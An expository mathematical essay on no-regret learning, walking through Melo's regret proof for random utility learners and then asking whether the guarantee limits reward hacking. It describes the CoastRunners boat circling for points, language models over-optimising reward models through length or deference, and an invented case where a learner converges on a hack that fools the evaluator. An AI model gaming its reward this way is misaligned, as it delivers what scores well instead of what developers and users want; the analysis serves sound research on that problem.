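# What No-Regret Learning Guarantees About Reward Hacking

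## Regret, random choice and proxy rewards

No-regret learning is the theory of repeated decisions. In each round, a learner chooses among the same options, sees what reward each would have given, and adjusts its later choices. Some quite simple rules for doing this earn nearly as much per round, in the long run, as the best single option would have earned, whatever the sequence of rewards. Reward hacking is a problem in training AI systems. Developers often cannot measure what they want, so they train on something they can measure, and sometimes the system learns to score well on that measure by behaving in a way nobody wanted. Training is also a long series of adjustments in response to rewards, so one might hope that the no-regret guarantee offers some protection against reward hacking.

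### Regret

Suppose a learner has N options. In each round, it commits to a probability of choosing each option before it sees the payoff vector, which lists what every option would have earned in that round. Its expected payoff is the average of those payoffs, weighted by its probabilities. The theory requires payoffs to stay within a fixed range, but they may drift or jump, or an opponent may set them to make the learner do badly.

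Take a commuter who chooses between car and bus on three mornings.

| Morning | Car would pay | Bus would pay | Probability of car | Probability of bus | Expected payoff earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Total | 1.6 | 1.2 | | | 1.17 |

Regret is the total payoff of the best fixed option in hindsight minus the total payoff the learner earned. The best fixed option here is the car, with 1.6, so the commuter's regret is 1.6 − 1.17 = 0.43, or about 0.14 per morning. In general, if $u_{i,t}$ is the payoff of option $i$ in round $t$ and $x_{i,t}$ is the probability the learner gave it, regret after $T$ rounds is

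$$R_T = \max_i \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_{i,t} \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_{i,t}\,u_{i,t}.$$

A learner is Hannan consistent, or "no-regret", if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, so that its average regret goes to zero or below (a learner can beat the best fixed option). The term "no-regret" is a little misleading, because total regret may still grow without limit. Suppose one learner's regret is the square root of T and another's is one tenth of T. After 100 rounds, both have a regret of 10. After a million rounds, the first has a regret of 1,000, or a thousandth of a point per round, while the second has a regret of 100,000, which is still a tenth of a point per round. The sign of failure is therefore regret that grows in proportion to T, rather than a large total.

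Regret measures a learner's performance relative to a single fixed option. An absolute standard would be hopeless, because with two possible answers and arbitrary data, no learner can guarantee being right more than half the time (Hazan 2019, *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization*). Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, motivates the fixed option by starting from an easier case, in which the data are independent draws from one fixed distribution. A player who knew that distribution would make the same best choice every round. The definition of regret uses the same comparison without the assumption about the data. Orabona concedes that for arbitrary data, a single fixed choice is no longer obviously the right comparison, only a useful and simple one.

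A learner cannot meet even this standard if it puts all its weight on one option each round and an opponent can predict which. Hazan proves this in a few lines. In each round, one of two options gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, and the opponent assigns the 0 to whichever option the learner is about to pick. After T rounds the learner's total reward is 0. One of the two options must have given a reward of 1 in at least half the rounds, so regret is at least T/2, and Hannan consistency rules out regret that grows in proportion to T. A learner therefore has to spread its weight across options, and the standard way to do that is to choose at random.

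### Random choice

James Hannan, a statistician at Michigan State University, showed in 1957 that randomness is enough. His rule tracks the total reward each option would have given so far, adds a new random amount to each total, and picks the option with the highest sum. Without the random amounts, the rule becomes "fictitious play", which picks the option that has done best so far. *Sampled Fictitious Play is Hannan Consistent* (2016) notes that fictitious play is not Hannan consistent.

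Hannan had been an Army weather forecaster in the Second World War. In *A Conversation with James Hannan* (Gilliland and Ramamoorthi, 2010), he described searching old records for days that matched the current one and forecasting the weather that had usually followed. He agreed that this was something like playing against the past. The 1957 paper was hard to read, and for decades few people beyond his students knew its specific results. Computer scientists rediscovered them in the 1990s. According to Gilliland and Ramamoorthi, the term "Hannan consistency" may be as recent as 2001, when the game theorists Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell used it.

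Hannan's construction, a payoff plus a random shock, also appears in economists' random utility models, where a chooser takes the option with the highest sum of the two. For the commuter, the car and the bus each have a payoff that reflects travel time and cost. The shocks vary from morning to morning and might be rain, a headache, or a good book that makes the bus more appealing. The probability of taking the car is the probability that its sum is higher than the bus's.

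The shocks can be interpreted in two ways, and the mathematics is the same under both. The psychologists who began this line of work, Louis Thurstone in 1927 and Duncan Luce in 1959, treated choice itself as random. Daniel McFadden, who made the idea usable in economics in the 1970s, assumed that each person chooses deterministically and that the randomness represents what the analyst cannot observe. The background paper for the 2000 Nobel Prize, which McFadden shared, draws this contrast.

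If the shocks are independent and follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities take a simple form called the logit rule:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{v_i/\eta}}{\sum_{j} e^{v_j/\eta}},$$

where $v_i$ is the payoff of option $i$ and the randomness parameter η is the scale of the shocks. When η is large the probabilities are nearly equal, and as it shrinks towards zero the best option takes everything. With payoffs of 1 and 0, the better option gets a probability of 0.52 at η = 10, of 0.73 at η = 1, and of more than 0.9999 at η = 0.1. Machine-learning researchers know the same rule as softmax or exponential weights, and many of their texts use the letter η for the inverse quantity, so that a large η there means less randomness.

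Luce derived the formula from the axiom that the odds between any two options should not depend on what else is on offer. In 1960, the economist Jacob Marschak showed that this axiom is compatible with people maximising utility (Train 2010, chapter *Logit*). McFadden then gave the formula an economic derivation and applied it to data. Before San Francisco's BART rail system opened, he and his team surveyed travellers and used the model to forecast that BART would carry 6.3 per cent of work trips. The official forecast was about 15 per cent. The actual figure in 1975 was 6.2 per cent, though McFadden admitted in *Access Magazine* that his team had been right partly for the wrong reasons, having overestimated how far people would walk to a station.

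The commuter in the table was following the logit rule with η = 1, using past totals in place of known payoffs. After the first morning the totals were 1 and 0, which gives the probability of 0.73. After the second morning the totals were equal, so the probabilities were too.

Each round, Follow-The-Regularized-Leader (FTRL) picks the choice probabilities that maximise past total payoff minus a regulariser, a penalty on those probabilities that keeps the learner from putting all its weight on one option. FTRL contains no shocks, but Melo (2025), in *Learning in Random Utility Models via Online Decision Problems*, proved that for a broad class of shock distributions it yields the same choice probabilities as a random utility model fed with past total payoffs. Melo also proved that for these distributions the resulting learner is Hannan consistent.

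### True reward and proxy reward

The analysis so far assumes that the payoffs measure what people care about. This is true for the commuter but often false in the training of AI systems.

Reinforcement learning trains a system by giving it numerical rewards for its behaviour and adjusting it towards behaviour that earns more. The true reward is the payoff that measures what the designers want. The proxy reward is the payoff the system is trained on, which may differ from the true reward. Reward hacking means earning high proxy reward through behaviour that has low true reward.

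The standard example of reward hacking is an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which the player earns points by hitting targets along the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how the researchers assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each pass to catch them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players, and higher than anyone could by completing the course normally.

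The agent learned a very good policy (a rule for choosing actions) for the reward it was given. DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a reward that was added to help the agent along but changed the optimal policy from racing to circling. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, model the case with two reward functions that agree on most trajectories but differ in the loop, where the observed reward is high and the true reward is zero. They also explain why this is worse than ordinary noise. Most reinforcement learning methods can cope with a reward that is sometimes too high and sometimes too low, because the errors average out. In the lagoon the observed reward is always too high, so another thousand laps would not correct the error.

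Large language models are also trained on proxy rewards. Developers commonly train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then optimise the language model against its predictions. Others use an AI judge, or automatic checks such as unit tests for code. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats all of these as lossy summaries of what people want. A single score can't capture every quality of a good answer, so easily produced features that correlate with quality, such as length or a deferential tone, end up determining much of the score.

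Proxies like these are harder to deal with than the boat because they usually work for a while. Early in training, a higher proxy reward tends to go with better answers. Under stronger optimisation, the model moves towards outputs that were rare or absent in the evaluator's training data, and the score stops tracking quality. Over-optimisation is the stage at which further gains in proxy reward come with losses in true reward. For example, answers might first get longer because they are more thorough, then keep getting longer because longer answers score higher.

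Researchers have not agreed on a single formal definition of reward hacking. Laidlaw (2025) opened a talk, *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, with the same boat and conceded that people mostly know reward hacking when they see it. He defines it relative to a distribution of behaviours, outside which pursuing the proxy does damage. The boat's behaviour counts as reward hacking under any reasonable definition.

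### Two kinds of regret

Proxy regret is regret computed with the proxy reward, and true regret is regret computed with the true reward. Suppose an agent can either race or circle in each episode, and that finishing the race has a true reward of 1 while circling has a true reward of 0. An agent that has settled on circling has almost no proxy regret, because racing would have earned less proxy reward. Its true regret grows in proportion to T, rising by 1 with every episode.

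The boat example shows that being a no-regret learner does not, by itself, limit how badly a trained system does on the true reward. But the example is extreme, because the proxy is badly wrong about one option and the agent is free to choose that option forever. Many proxies are only slightly wrong, some learners occasionally observe the true reward, and developers often penalise a model for straying far from a version they already trust. It is much less clear whether a no-regret guarantee adds any protection under these conditions, or whether the conditions alone provide it.

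Melo writes about consumers and players of games, and makes no claim about AI safety. He calls past payoffs a "proxy" because they stand in for utilities the chooser does not yet know, but in his model the payoffs that come in each round are the ones that count. His theorem was not meant to cover a learner trained on the wrong payoffs, so anyone applying it to reward hacking has to start with what the proof uses.

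## Why a learner that chooses at random can have vanishing regret

Melo's proof follows a single quantity from round to round. Economists call it the social surplus, and it is the payoff, shock included, that a chooser can expect from taking the option with the highest sum of past total and random shock:

$$\varphi(\theta_t)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{j}\{\theta_{j,t}+\eta\,\varepsilon_j\}\Big].$$

Here $\theta_{j,t}$ is the total payoff that option $j$ would have earned up to round $t$, $\varepsilon_j$ is its mean-zero shock, and η is the randomness parameter.

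The commuter follows the logit rule with η = 1, so the surplus is the natural logarithm of $e^{\text{car total}}+e^{\text{bus total}}$. Before the first morning both totals are 0, but the surplus is 0.69 because the commuter gets the larger of two shocks. After the first morning the totals are 1 and 0, and the surplus is 1.31.

### From surplus to choice probabilities

Suppose the car's total goes up by a hundredth of a point. Whenever the shocks make the car the winner, the winning sum goes up by a hundredth too. Whenever the bus wins, the winning sum stays where it was, apart from a sliver of near-ties. So the surplus rises by a hundredth times the probability that the car wins. In general,

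$$\frac{\partial \varphi(\theta_t)}{\partial \theta_{i,t}}=P(\text{option } i \text{ has the highest sum}),$$

which economists know as the Williams–Daly–Zachary theorem. The list of these slopes, the gradient of φ, is therefore the list of choice probabilities.

Melo turns this into a learning rule, the Social Surplus Algorithm:

1. Set every option's total to zero.
2. Choose among the options with probabilities $x_t=\nabla\varphi(\theta_{t-1})$.
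3. Observe the payoff vector $u_t$ and earn the expected payoff $\sum_i x_{i,t}u_{i,t}$.
4. Add $u_t$ to the totals and return to step 2.

Hannan's rule draws one set of shocks per round and picks the winner. Melo's rule computes the probability that each option wins across all possible draws. The two rules make the same choices on average, but the surplus is a smooth function, so calculus can replace most of the probability theory.

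### The proof

The surplus $\varphi(\theta_T)$ is at least $\max_i\theta_{i,T}$, which is what the best fixed option earned. A chooser who ignored the shocks and always took the option with the highest total would get that total on average, because the shocks average zero. Taking the option with the highest sum of total and shock can't be worse.

Next, consider how much the surplus can rise in one round. If its slopes stayed constant during the round, the rise would be each option's payoff times its slope, added up. The slopes are the learner's own probabilities, so this is the payoff the learner earned. The slopes do change a little as the totals change, which adds a curvature term $D_t$:

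$$\varphi(\theta_t)-\varphi(\theta_{t-1})=\sum_i x_{i,t}u_{i,t}+D_t.$$

Adding up all the rounds, the final surplus equals the starting surplus plus everything the learner earned plus all the curvature terms. Since the final surplus is at least the best option's total,

$$R_T\;\le\;\varphi(0)+\sum_{t=1}^{T}D_t.$$

The commuter's three mornings show the accounting.

| Morning | Surplus before | Surplus after | Rise | Payoff earned | Curvature term |
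|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 1.31 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.69 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 1.69 | 2.11 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Total | | | 1.42 | 1.17 | 0.25 |

Regret can be at most 0.69 + 0.25 = 0.94. The commuter's actual regret was 0.43. The difference of 0.51 is how much the final surplus, 2.11, exceeds the car's total of 1.6.

It remains to bound the two pieces without knowing the payoffs. The starting surplus is η times $m$, where $m$ is the expected value of the largest shock. If no payoff is larger than $u_{\max}$ in size, each curvature term is at most $L u_{\max}^2/2\eta$, where $L$ is a constant that depends on the shock distribution. So

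$$R_T\;\le\;\eta m+\frac{L\,u_{\max}^2}{2\eta}\,T.$$

A larger η raises the starting surplus and lowers the curvature terms. The best compromise makes the two parts equal, at $\eta=u_{\max}\sqrt{LT/2m}$, and gives

$$R_T\;\le\;u_{\max}\sqrt{2mLT}.$$

This is Melo's main theorem. The bound grows with the square root of T, so average regret shrinks towards zero as T increases. (The constant in the last line of his proof is too large by a factor of √2, but the one in the theorem is correct.)

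The random shocks limit the curvature term. Without them, the surplus is the larger of the two totals, which has a kink wherever the totals tie, and the learner always chooses the option that is ahead. Hazan's opponent rewards only the option the learner is about to pass over, which brings the totals back to a tie every second round. From each tie, the larger total rises by one point while the learner earns nothing, so the curvature terms add up in proportion to T. The shocks smooth out the kink, so one round's payoffs can change the learner's choice probabilities only slightly.

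### The norm and the mean

There are two technical points on which the paper's wording needs care.

The proof requires that if no single option's total moves by more than δ, the changes in the choice probabilities, summed over all options, come to at most $L\delta/\eta$. This condition uses the maximum norm for the totals and the sum norm for the probabilities. As printed, Melo's Lemma 1 uses the sum norm for both, which makes it a weaker statement. Payoffs of size $u_{\max}$ on each of N options sum to $N u_{\max}$, so a proof that relied on the printed lemma would have an extra factor of √N in its final bound, or about 32 with a thousand options.

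This slip in the statement does not affect the theorem. Müller, Nesterov and Shikhman (2019), in *Discrete choice prox-functions on the simplex*, derive the maximum-norm version from the second derivatives of the surplus. Raising one option's total can only lower the other options' probabilities, and the changes must sum to zero. The absolute values of the second derivatives therefore add up to twice the sum of the diagonal ones, and Melo assumes a limit on that diagonal sum. His later lemma bounding the curvature term uses the maximum norm correctly. Melo and Müller (2023), in *Discrete Choice Multi-Armed Bandits*, restate the result with the maximum norm throughout.

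Melo assumes shocks with a mean of zero, but then applies the theorem to the logit model, whose standard Gumbel shocks have a mean of 0.577. Subtracting 0.577 from every shock fixes this. It changes no choice, since every option loses the same amount, and it lowers the expected largest of N shocks from ln N + 0.577 to ln N. In the example that follows, using the larger figure would give a bound of 159 instead of the correct 118.

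### The logit bound

For logit shocks, then, $m=\ln N$. The curvature term also has a simple meaning: it is the variance of the round's payoffs across the options, divided by 2η, with each option weighted by a probability somewhere between its old and new values. Numbers between $-u_{\max}$ and $u_{\max}$ can't have a variance above $u_{\max}^2$, so $L=1$. Müller and colleagues reach the same constant by another route. (Melo's condition on the diagonal sum would by itself give a value approaching 2 when there are many options, so the logit case does need this finer calculation.) The result is

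$$R_T\;\le\;u_{\max}\sqrt{2T\ln N}.$$

With two options, 10,000 rounds and payoffs between -1 and 1, the best η is about 84.9 and the regret bound is about 118, or 0.012 a round. Half of the bound comes from the starting surplus and half from the curvature terms. At this η, the learner responds slowly to a lead. It chooses an option that is 10 points ahead with probability 0.53 and one that is 100 points ahead with probability 0.76. The probability gets close to 1 only when the lead reaches several hundred points.

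A million rounds would raise the bound on total regret to about 1,177 and lower the bound on average regret to 0.0012. The number of options matters much less. With 10,000 rounds, the bound on total regret is 372 for a thousand options and 526 for a million.

If all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, we can halve the bound by subtracting 0.5 from every payoff and resetting η to match. The subtraction reduces $u_{\max}$ to 0.5 without changing the choices or the regret, and the bound falls from 118 to 59.

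The choice of η depends on T, so the learner must know in advance how many rounds it will play. If η stays fixed as the number of rounds grows, the guarantee fails. Suppose the commuter uses η = 1 and the first two mornings repeat forever, with a point for the car and then a point for the bus. The commuter earns 0.50 + 0.27 = 0.77 over each pair of mornings, but would have earned 1 by always taking the car or always taking the bus. Average regret stays at about 0.12 a morning. With η = 84.9, total regret over the same 10,000 mornings is about 15.

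*A continuous-time approach to online optimization* (Kwon and Mertikopoulos, 2017) makes the general point that a constant parameter does not guarantee vanishing regret. It proves that a parameter that changes over time does, at the same square-root rate and without advance knowledge of T. The paper's parameter is the inverse of Melo's, so it decreases where his would increase. An older way to handle an unknown T, the "doubling trick", divides time into ever longer blocks and restarts the learner in each with an η suited to the block's length.

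All these bounds concern expected payoffs, but an actual commuter either drives or takes the bus. Kwon and Mertikopoulos cite a standard result that if average regret vanishes in expectation for every sequence of payoffs, then the average regret from the choices actually drawn also vanishes with probability one.

### Shocks that move together

The logit rule assumes that shocks are independent across options, which is often unrealistic. Suppose the commuter can drive or take either of two nearly identical bus lines. Rain makes both bus lines less attractive at once, so their shocks are correlated. If all three options have the same payoff, the logit rule gives each a probability of one third, so adding the second bus line takes travellers from the car and the first bus line in equal proportion.

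The nested logit model puts similar options into groups, called nests, and allows the shocks within a nest to be correlated. Each nest has a parameter λ between 0 and 1, and 1 − λ measures how strongly its shocks are correlated. With λ = 0.5 for the bus nest, the car's probability is 0.41 and each bus's is 0.29. Choice probabilities still have an explicit formula, which multiplies the probability of choosing a nest by the probability of choosing an option within it.

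For this family, and for a more general one in which nests may overlap, Melo proves that

$$R_T\;\le\;u_{\max}\sqrt{2T\ln N\left(\frac{2}{\lambda_{\min}}-1\right)},$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest of the nest parameters. If every λ is 1, the extra factor is 1 and the logit bound returns. With λ = 0.5 it is 3, which multiplies the bound by √3. For the commuter with three options and 10,000 mornings, the logit bound is 148 and the nested-logit bound is 257.

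Part of that increase comes from loose estimates. For nests that don't overlap, Müller and colleagues give a sharper constant, $1/\lambda_{\min}$, which reduces 257 to 210. Melo and Müller also show that the expected largest shock lies between $\lambda_{\min}\ln N$ and $\ln N$. In this example it is 0.88, while Melo's formula uses 1.10. Using 0.88 instead gives 188.

As λ approaches zero, the shocks within a nest become identical and stop affecting which of its members wins. The learner then goes back to picking whichever option in the nest has done best so far, which an opponent can exploit. Random shocks therefore protect the learner only if they differ between options.

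For shocks with no special structure, the general estimates can be very poor. Müller and colleagues give a value of $L$ for any independent, identically distributed shocks whose density has a peak, but it grows with the square of the number of options. For a thousand options and normally distributed shocks, it is about 800,000. *Online Linear Optimization via Smoothing* (Abernethy, Lee and colleagues, 2014) had already calculated the normal case directly, and its estimate corresponds to a value of about 7. Both values make the learner Hannan consistent, but with the larger one the guarantee would become meaningful only after an enormous number of rounds.

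### The same learner without shocks

To find the FTRL regulariser that matches a given shock distribution, Melo takes the convex conjugate of the surplus:

$$\mathcal{R}(x)=\sup_{\theta}\Big\{\sum_i\theta_i x_i-\varphi(\theta)\Big\}.$$

By this definition, $\mathcal{R}(x)$ is at least $\sum_i\theta_i x_i-\varphi(\theta)$ for any totals θ. Rearranged, that is

$$\sum_i\theta_i x_i-\mathcal{R}(x)\;\le\;\varphi(\theta).$$

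The left-hand side is what FTRL maximises, total past payoff minus a regulariser. The two sides are equal only when $x$ is the gradient of φ at θ. So FTRL picks the same probabilities as the random utility model in every round, and the regret bound carries over unchanged. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (2017), which Melo wrote with three other economists, set out the same duality for one-off choices and named the negative of this conjugate "generalized entropy".

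For logit shocks the regulariser is $\eta\sum_i x_i\ln x_i$, which is −η times the ordinary entropy. After the first morning, the commuter's totals are 1 and 0. Choosing the car for certain scores 1 for past payoff plus 0 for entropy, which makes 1. An even split scores 0.50 + 0.69 = 1.19. The logit probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27 score 0.73 + 0.58 = 1.31, which is the maximum and equals the surplus.

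The entropy can be interpreted in terms of shocks, because Melo shows that the regulariser is minus η times the average shock of the winning option. The commuter takes the bus only when something makes it unusually attractive, so the bus's average shock when it wins is high, at 1.31. The car wins more easily, and its average winning shock is 0.31. Weighting these by how often each option wins gives the overall average of 0.58. A learner that put all its weight on one option would lose the benefit of choosing each option when its shock is favourable, and FTRL's penalty accounts for exactly that loss.

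Nested logit has an explicit regulariser too. Müller and colleagues write it out, and Melo's 2022 version of the paper proposes it for FTRL. When η = 1 it is

$$\sum_k\lambda_k\sum_{i\in k}x_i\ln x_i+\sum_k(1-\lambda_k)X_k\ln X_k,$$

where $X_k$ is the total probability of nest $k$. It penalises the learner partly for concentrating on one option and partly for concentrating on one nest. For most other shock distributions nobody has an explicit formula, but the regret bound doesn't require one.

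Every shock distribution that Melo allows yields a regulariser, but some regularisers correspond to no such distribution. For example, Kwon and Mertikopoulos discuss FTRL with a penalty of half the sum of squared probabilities. Given totals of 5 and 0, that learner puts all its weight on the first option, whereas Melo's shocks can be arbitrarily large and so always leave the second option some chance. Abernethy and colleagues prove an exact match between regularisers and shock distributions for two options, if bounded shocks are allowed, but note that no such match exists in general. So a broad class of FTRL learners, including the one with entropy, are random utility models, but not all FTRL learners are. The usual FTRL analysis can still guarantee vanishing regret for a regulariser outside this class.

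### What was already known

Melo acknowledges that much of the mathematics is older than his paper. Abernethy and colleagues studied learners whose choices are the gradient of a smooth function of past totals. They split the regret into two errors, one from replacing the maximum with a smooth function and one from that function's curvature. Melo's bound has the same two parts. They also listed the constants for exponential weights, ln N and 1, which already give the logit bound.

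Some of their results improve on Melo's. Their bound for normal shocks uses the sum of the squares of each round's largest payoff instead of Melo's worst case, $T u_{\max}^2$, so it is tighter when payoffs turn out small. They also give a version that sets η from the payoffs seen so far and does not require knowing T in advance. With two options and 10,000 rounds of payoffs of size 1, this version guarantees a regret of at most about 333.

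Melo adds the link to the models economists estimate. Nested logit and its relatives have correlated shocks. Most of these models violate the conditions imposed in earlier potential-based proofs by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi and by Hart and Mas-Colell. An economist who has fitted a nested logit model to travel data can now say that a traveller who used it to learn, with past totals in place of known payoffs, would have vanishing regret.

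He also extends the result to people who give extra weight to recent experience. In each round, the learner adds the average of the last S payoff vectors to its totals. If payoffs change by at most B from one round to the next, regret is at most $SB\sqrt{2mLT}$. This bound is lower than the main one when SB is less than $u_{\max}$. With S = 1 and B = 0.1, it falls from 118 to about 12, because each round's payoffs are then a good forecast of the next round's. When payoffs change a lot between rounds, the bound is worse, but regret still grows more slowly than T.

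### What the proof assumes

The proof allows even an opponent who knows the learner's rule to choose the payoffs, but it does require three things.

Payoffs must be bounded. If the payoff in one round could be arbitrarily large, an opponent could wait until the learner gave one option a probability of 0.9 and then assign a million points to a different one, causing a loss that the learner's earlier good choices could not make up for.

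The set of options must be finite and fixed. The number of options, N, can be very large, because the regret bound grows only with the logarithm of N. But the learner keeps a running total for every option from the first round, so the theorem doesn't cover options that appear later.

The learner must also see the payoff of every option in every round, including the options it didn't choose. A commuter who drives, for example, has to find out how the bus ride would have gone. Melo and Müller also treat the harder bandit problem, in which the learner sees only the payoff of the option it chose and has to estimate the rest. If it chooses an option that had a probability of 0.25 and the loss is 0.4, it records a loss of 1.6 for that option and zero for all the others. These records are correct on average but very noisy. Melo and Müller prove that for generalised nested logit learners, expected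 regret still grows more slowly than T when all payoffs are losses.

### Two meanings of "proxy"

Melo's "proxy (or estimate)" is the vector of past totals, a forecast built from real payoffs. It may be wrong about the next round, but that round's real payoff is then added to the total.

With a proxy reward, the totals measure the wrong quantity, as if the commuter added up an app's points for each trip when the goal was to get to work on time. Melo's proof uses the same vector $u_t$ to update the totals and to measure regret, so it doesn't cover cases where the payoffs the learner sees differ from the payoffs that matter.

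## What the guarantee says when the learner sees a proxy

Suppose that after each round the learner sees a proxy payoff $\tilde u_{i,t}$ for every option, while the designers care about a true payoff $u_{i,t}$. The proxy error is $e_{i,t}=\tilde u_{i,t}-u_{i,t}$. The learner sees neither the true payoffs nor the errors. Melo's theorem still applies, because it holds for any bounded payoffs, but it now bounds proxy regret.

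### Splitting true regret

Let $b$ be the truly best option, the one with the highest total true payoff over all T rounds. Replacing each true payoff in the definition of true regret with the proxy payoff minus the proxy error gives

$$R_T^{\text{true}}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\tilde u_{b,t}-\sum_i x_{i,t}\tilde u_{i,t}\Big)+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\sum_i x_{i,t}e_{i,t}-e_{b,t}\Big).$$

The first sum compares the learner's proxy payoff with the proxy payoff of $b$. Proxy regret makes the same comparison with the proxy's own best option, which earned at least as much proxy payoff as $b$ did. So

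$$R_T^{\text{true}}\;\le\;R_T^{\text{proxy}}+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\sum_i x_{i,t}e_{i,t}-e_{b,t}\Big).$$

The second part measures how much more the proxy overrates the learner's choices than it overrates the truly best option. Hannan consistency makes the first part small relative to T but has no effect on the second, because no step of the algorithm uses the proxy's errors.

With a fixed proxy, each option's score stays the same in every round, so Hannan consistency means only that the learner's average proxy payoff approaches the highest proxy score. If two options tie for that score, a learner that always picks either one has zero proxy regret, no matter how much the options differ in true reward.

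### Honest or hack

Here is an invented example. In each round an AI system either does a task honestly or uses a hack that fools the evaluator.

| Option | Proxy reward | True reward | Proxy error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Hack | 0.6 | −0.5 | 1.1 |

The proxy gives honest work its true payoff and scores the hack only a tenth of a point higher. The learner follows the logit rule for 10,000 rounds with η = 84.9, the value that gives the best bound for two options and payoffs between −1 and 1.

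The hack's lead in total proxy payoff grows by 0.1 a round. After $t$ rounds the probability of honest work is therefore $1/(1+e^{0.1t/84.9})$.

| Rounds played | Probability of honest work in the next round | Average proxy regret | Average true regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.47 | 0.049 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.24 | 0.036 | 0.64 |
| 3,000 | 0.03 | 0.019 | 0.81 |
| 10,000 | less than 0.00001 | 0.006 | 0.94 |

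In expectation, the learner does honest work in about 589 rounds and hacks in about 9,411. Each honest round earns 0.1 less proxy reward than hacking would, so its proxy regret is about 59, within the bound of 118. Each round of hacking earns 1 less true reward than honest work would, so its true regret is about 9,400 out of a possible 10,000.

A system that chose by coin toss every round would have a true regret of 5,000. Its proxy regret would be 500, or 0.05 a round, and that average would not shrink with more rounds, so the system would not be Hannan consistent. It would still do much better on the true reward than the Hannan-consistent learner.

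The split accounts for these numbers. The error part is 1.1 × 9,411, or about 10,350, and adding the proxy regret gives an upper bound of about 10,410. The actual figure is 1,000 lower because the first step of the bound compares the learner with the hack instead of with honest work, and the hack scores 0.1 more in each of 10,000 rounds.

### A floor under true regret

None of this depends on the logit rule. Suppose the proxy and the true rewards are fixed, and the learner can be any learner. Let Δ be the gap between the highest and second-highest proxy scores, and let D be the true reward lost in a round by choosing the option with the highest proxy score instead of the one with the highest true reward.

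Whenever the learner puts probability on anything other than the proxy's favourite, it gives up at least Δ in proxy reward per round's worth of probability. Its total probability on those other options therefore can't exceed $R_T^{\text{proxy}}/\Delta$. The rest goes to the proxy's favourite and costs D a round. The other options can't have a higher true reward than the best one, so they can't make up for this loss. Hence

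$$R_T^{\text{true}}\;\ge\;D\left(T-\frac{R_T^{\text{proxy}}}{\Delta}\right).$$

For a Hannan-consistent learner, $R_T^{\text{proxy}}/T$ goes to zero, so average true regret is at least D in the limit. In the example, where D is 1 and Δ is 0.1, a proxy regret of at most 118 implies a true regret of at least about 8,800. A tighter upper bound on proxy regret raises this lower bound on true regret.

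A narrow margin delays the drift but doesn't prevent it. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, the floor from the logit bound rises above zero once T exceeds $2\ln N/\Delta^2$. For two options (N = 2), that takes about 140 rounds when the margin Δ is 0.1, and about 1.4 million when it is 0.001.

So when the option the proxy ranks highest is a bad one, the no-regret property guarantees a bad outcome. This is a stronger conclusion than saying the property fails to protect against reward hacking, but it assumes the proxy stays wrong in the same way. If preference feedback gradually corrects the proxy, for example, the error part may also grow more slowly than T. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a guarantee of roughly order √T under stated assumptions.

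### When the proxy is good enough

The same split shows that a proxy does little harm when its errors are small. If no error is larger than ε in either direction, the error part is at most 2ε a round, because the proxy can overrate the learner's choice by at most ε and underrate the best option by at most ε. With ε = 0.01 and 10,000 rounds, true regret is at most 118 + 200 = 318.

The factor of 2 is necessary. Suppose honest work is worth 0.50 and scores 0.40, while a shortcut is worth 0.31 and scores 0.41. Each score is off by 0.10, but the learner drifts to the shortcut and loses 0.19 a round, nearly twice that error.

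Overestimates and underestimates don't matter equally, however. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, proved a tight bound for a decision-maker who simply picks the option with the highest proxy score. Rearranged, their bound on the true reward lost is

$$\big(\text{true reward of the best option}-\text{highest proxy score}\big)+\text{largest overestimate}.$$

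In the honest-or-hack example this gives (0.5 − 0.6) + 1.1 = 1, which is exactly the loss from the hack. A large overestimate of any one option can ruin the result, but underestimates do little damage as long as the proxy scores at least one good option about right. For instance, adding a thousand decent options that the proxy scores at −1 would not change the loss in this example.

This matters more as the number of options grows. Buckman and colleagues study systems that learn from a fixed set of past data. They argue that in most real tasks, bad policies vastly outnumber good ones and the data provide little information about most policies. Some policies will then have estimates that are far too high, and the policy with the highest estimate is likely to be bad.

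Errors that are the same for every option in a round are harmless, even if they are large and change from round to round. If a grader adds three points to every option on Fridays, the extra points cancel in the error part. They also leave the logit learner's choices unchanged, as any equal shift in payoffs does.

Errors that eventually stop also add only a limited amount to true regret. *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice* (Amir, Attias and colleagues, 2020) considers a learner whose feedback an adversary can alter, such as a recommendation system with some malicious users. The paper defines C as the sum of the largest error in each round. True regret is then at most the regret on the altered feedback plus 2C.

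Their main theorem gives a tighter bound but assumes that the true losses are independent draws from a fixed distribution. For a logit learner whose η grows with the square root of the round number, expected regret is at most a constant multiple of C plus an amount that does not depend on T. No learner can avoid regret proportional to C, because an adversary can use the first C rounds to make two options look identical, so that the learner has to guess between them.

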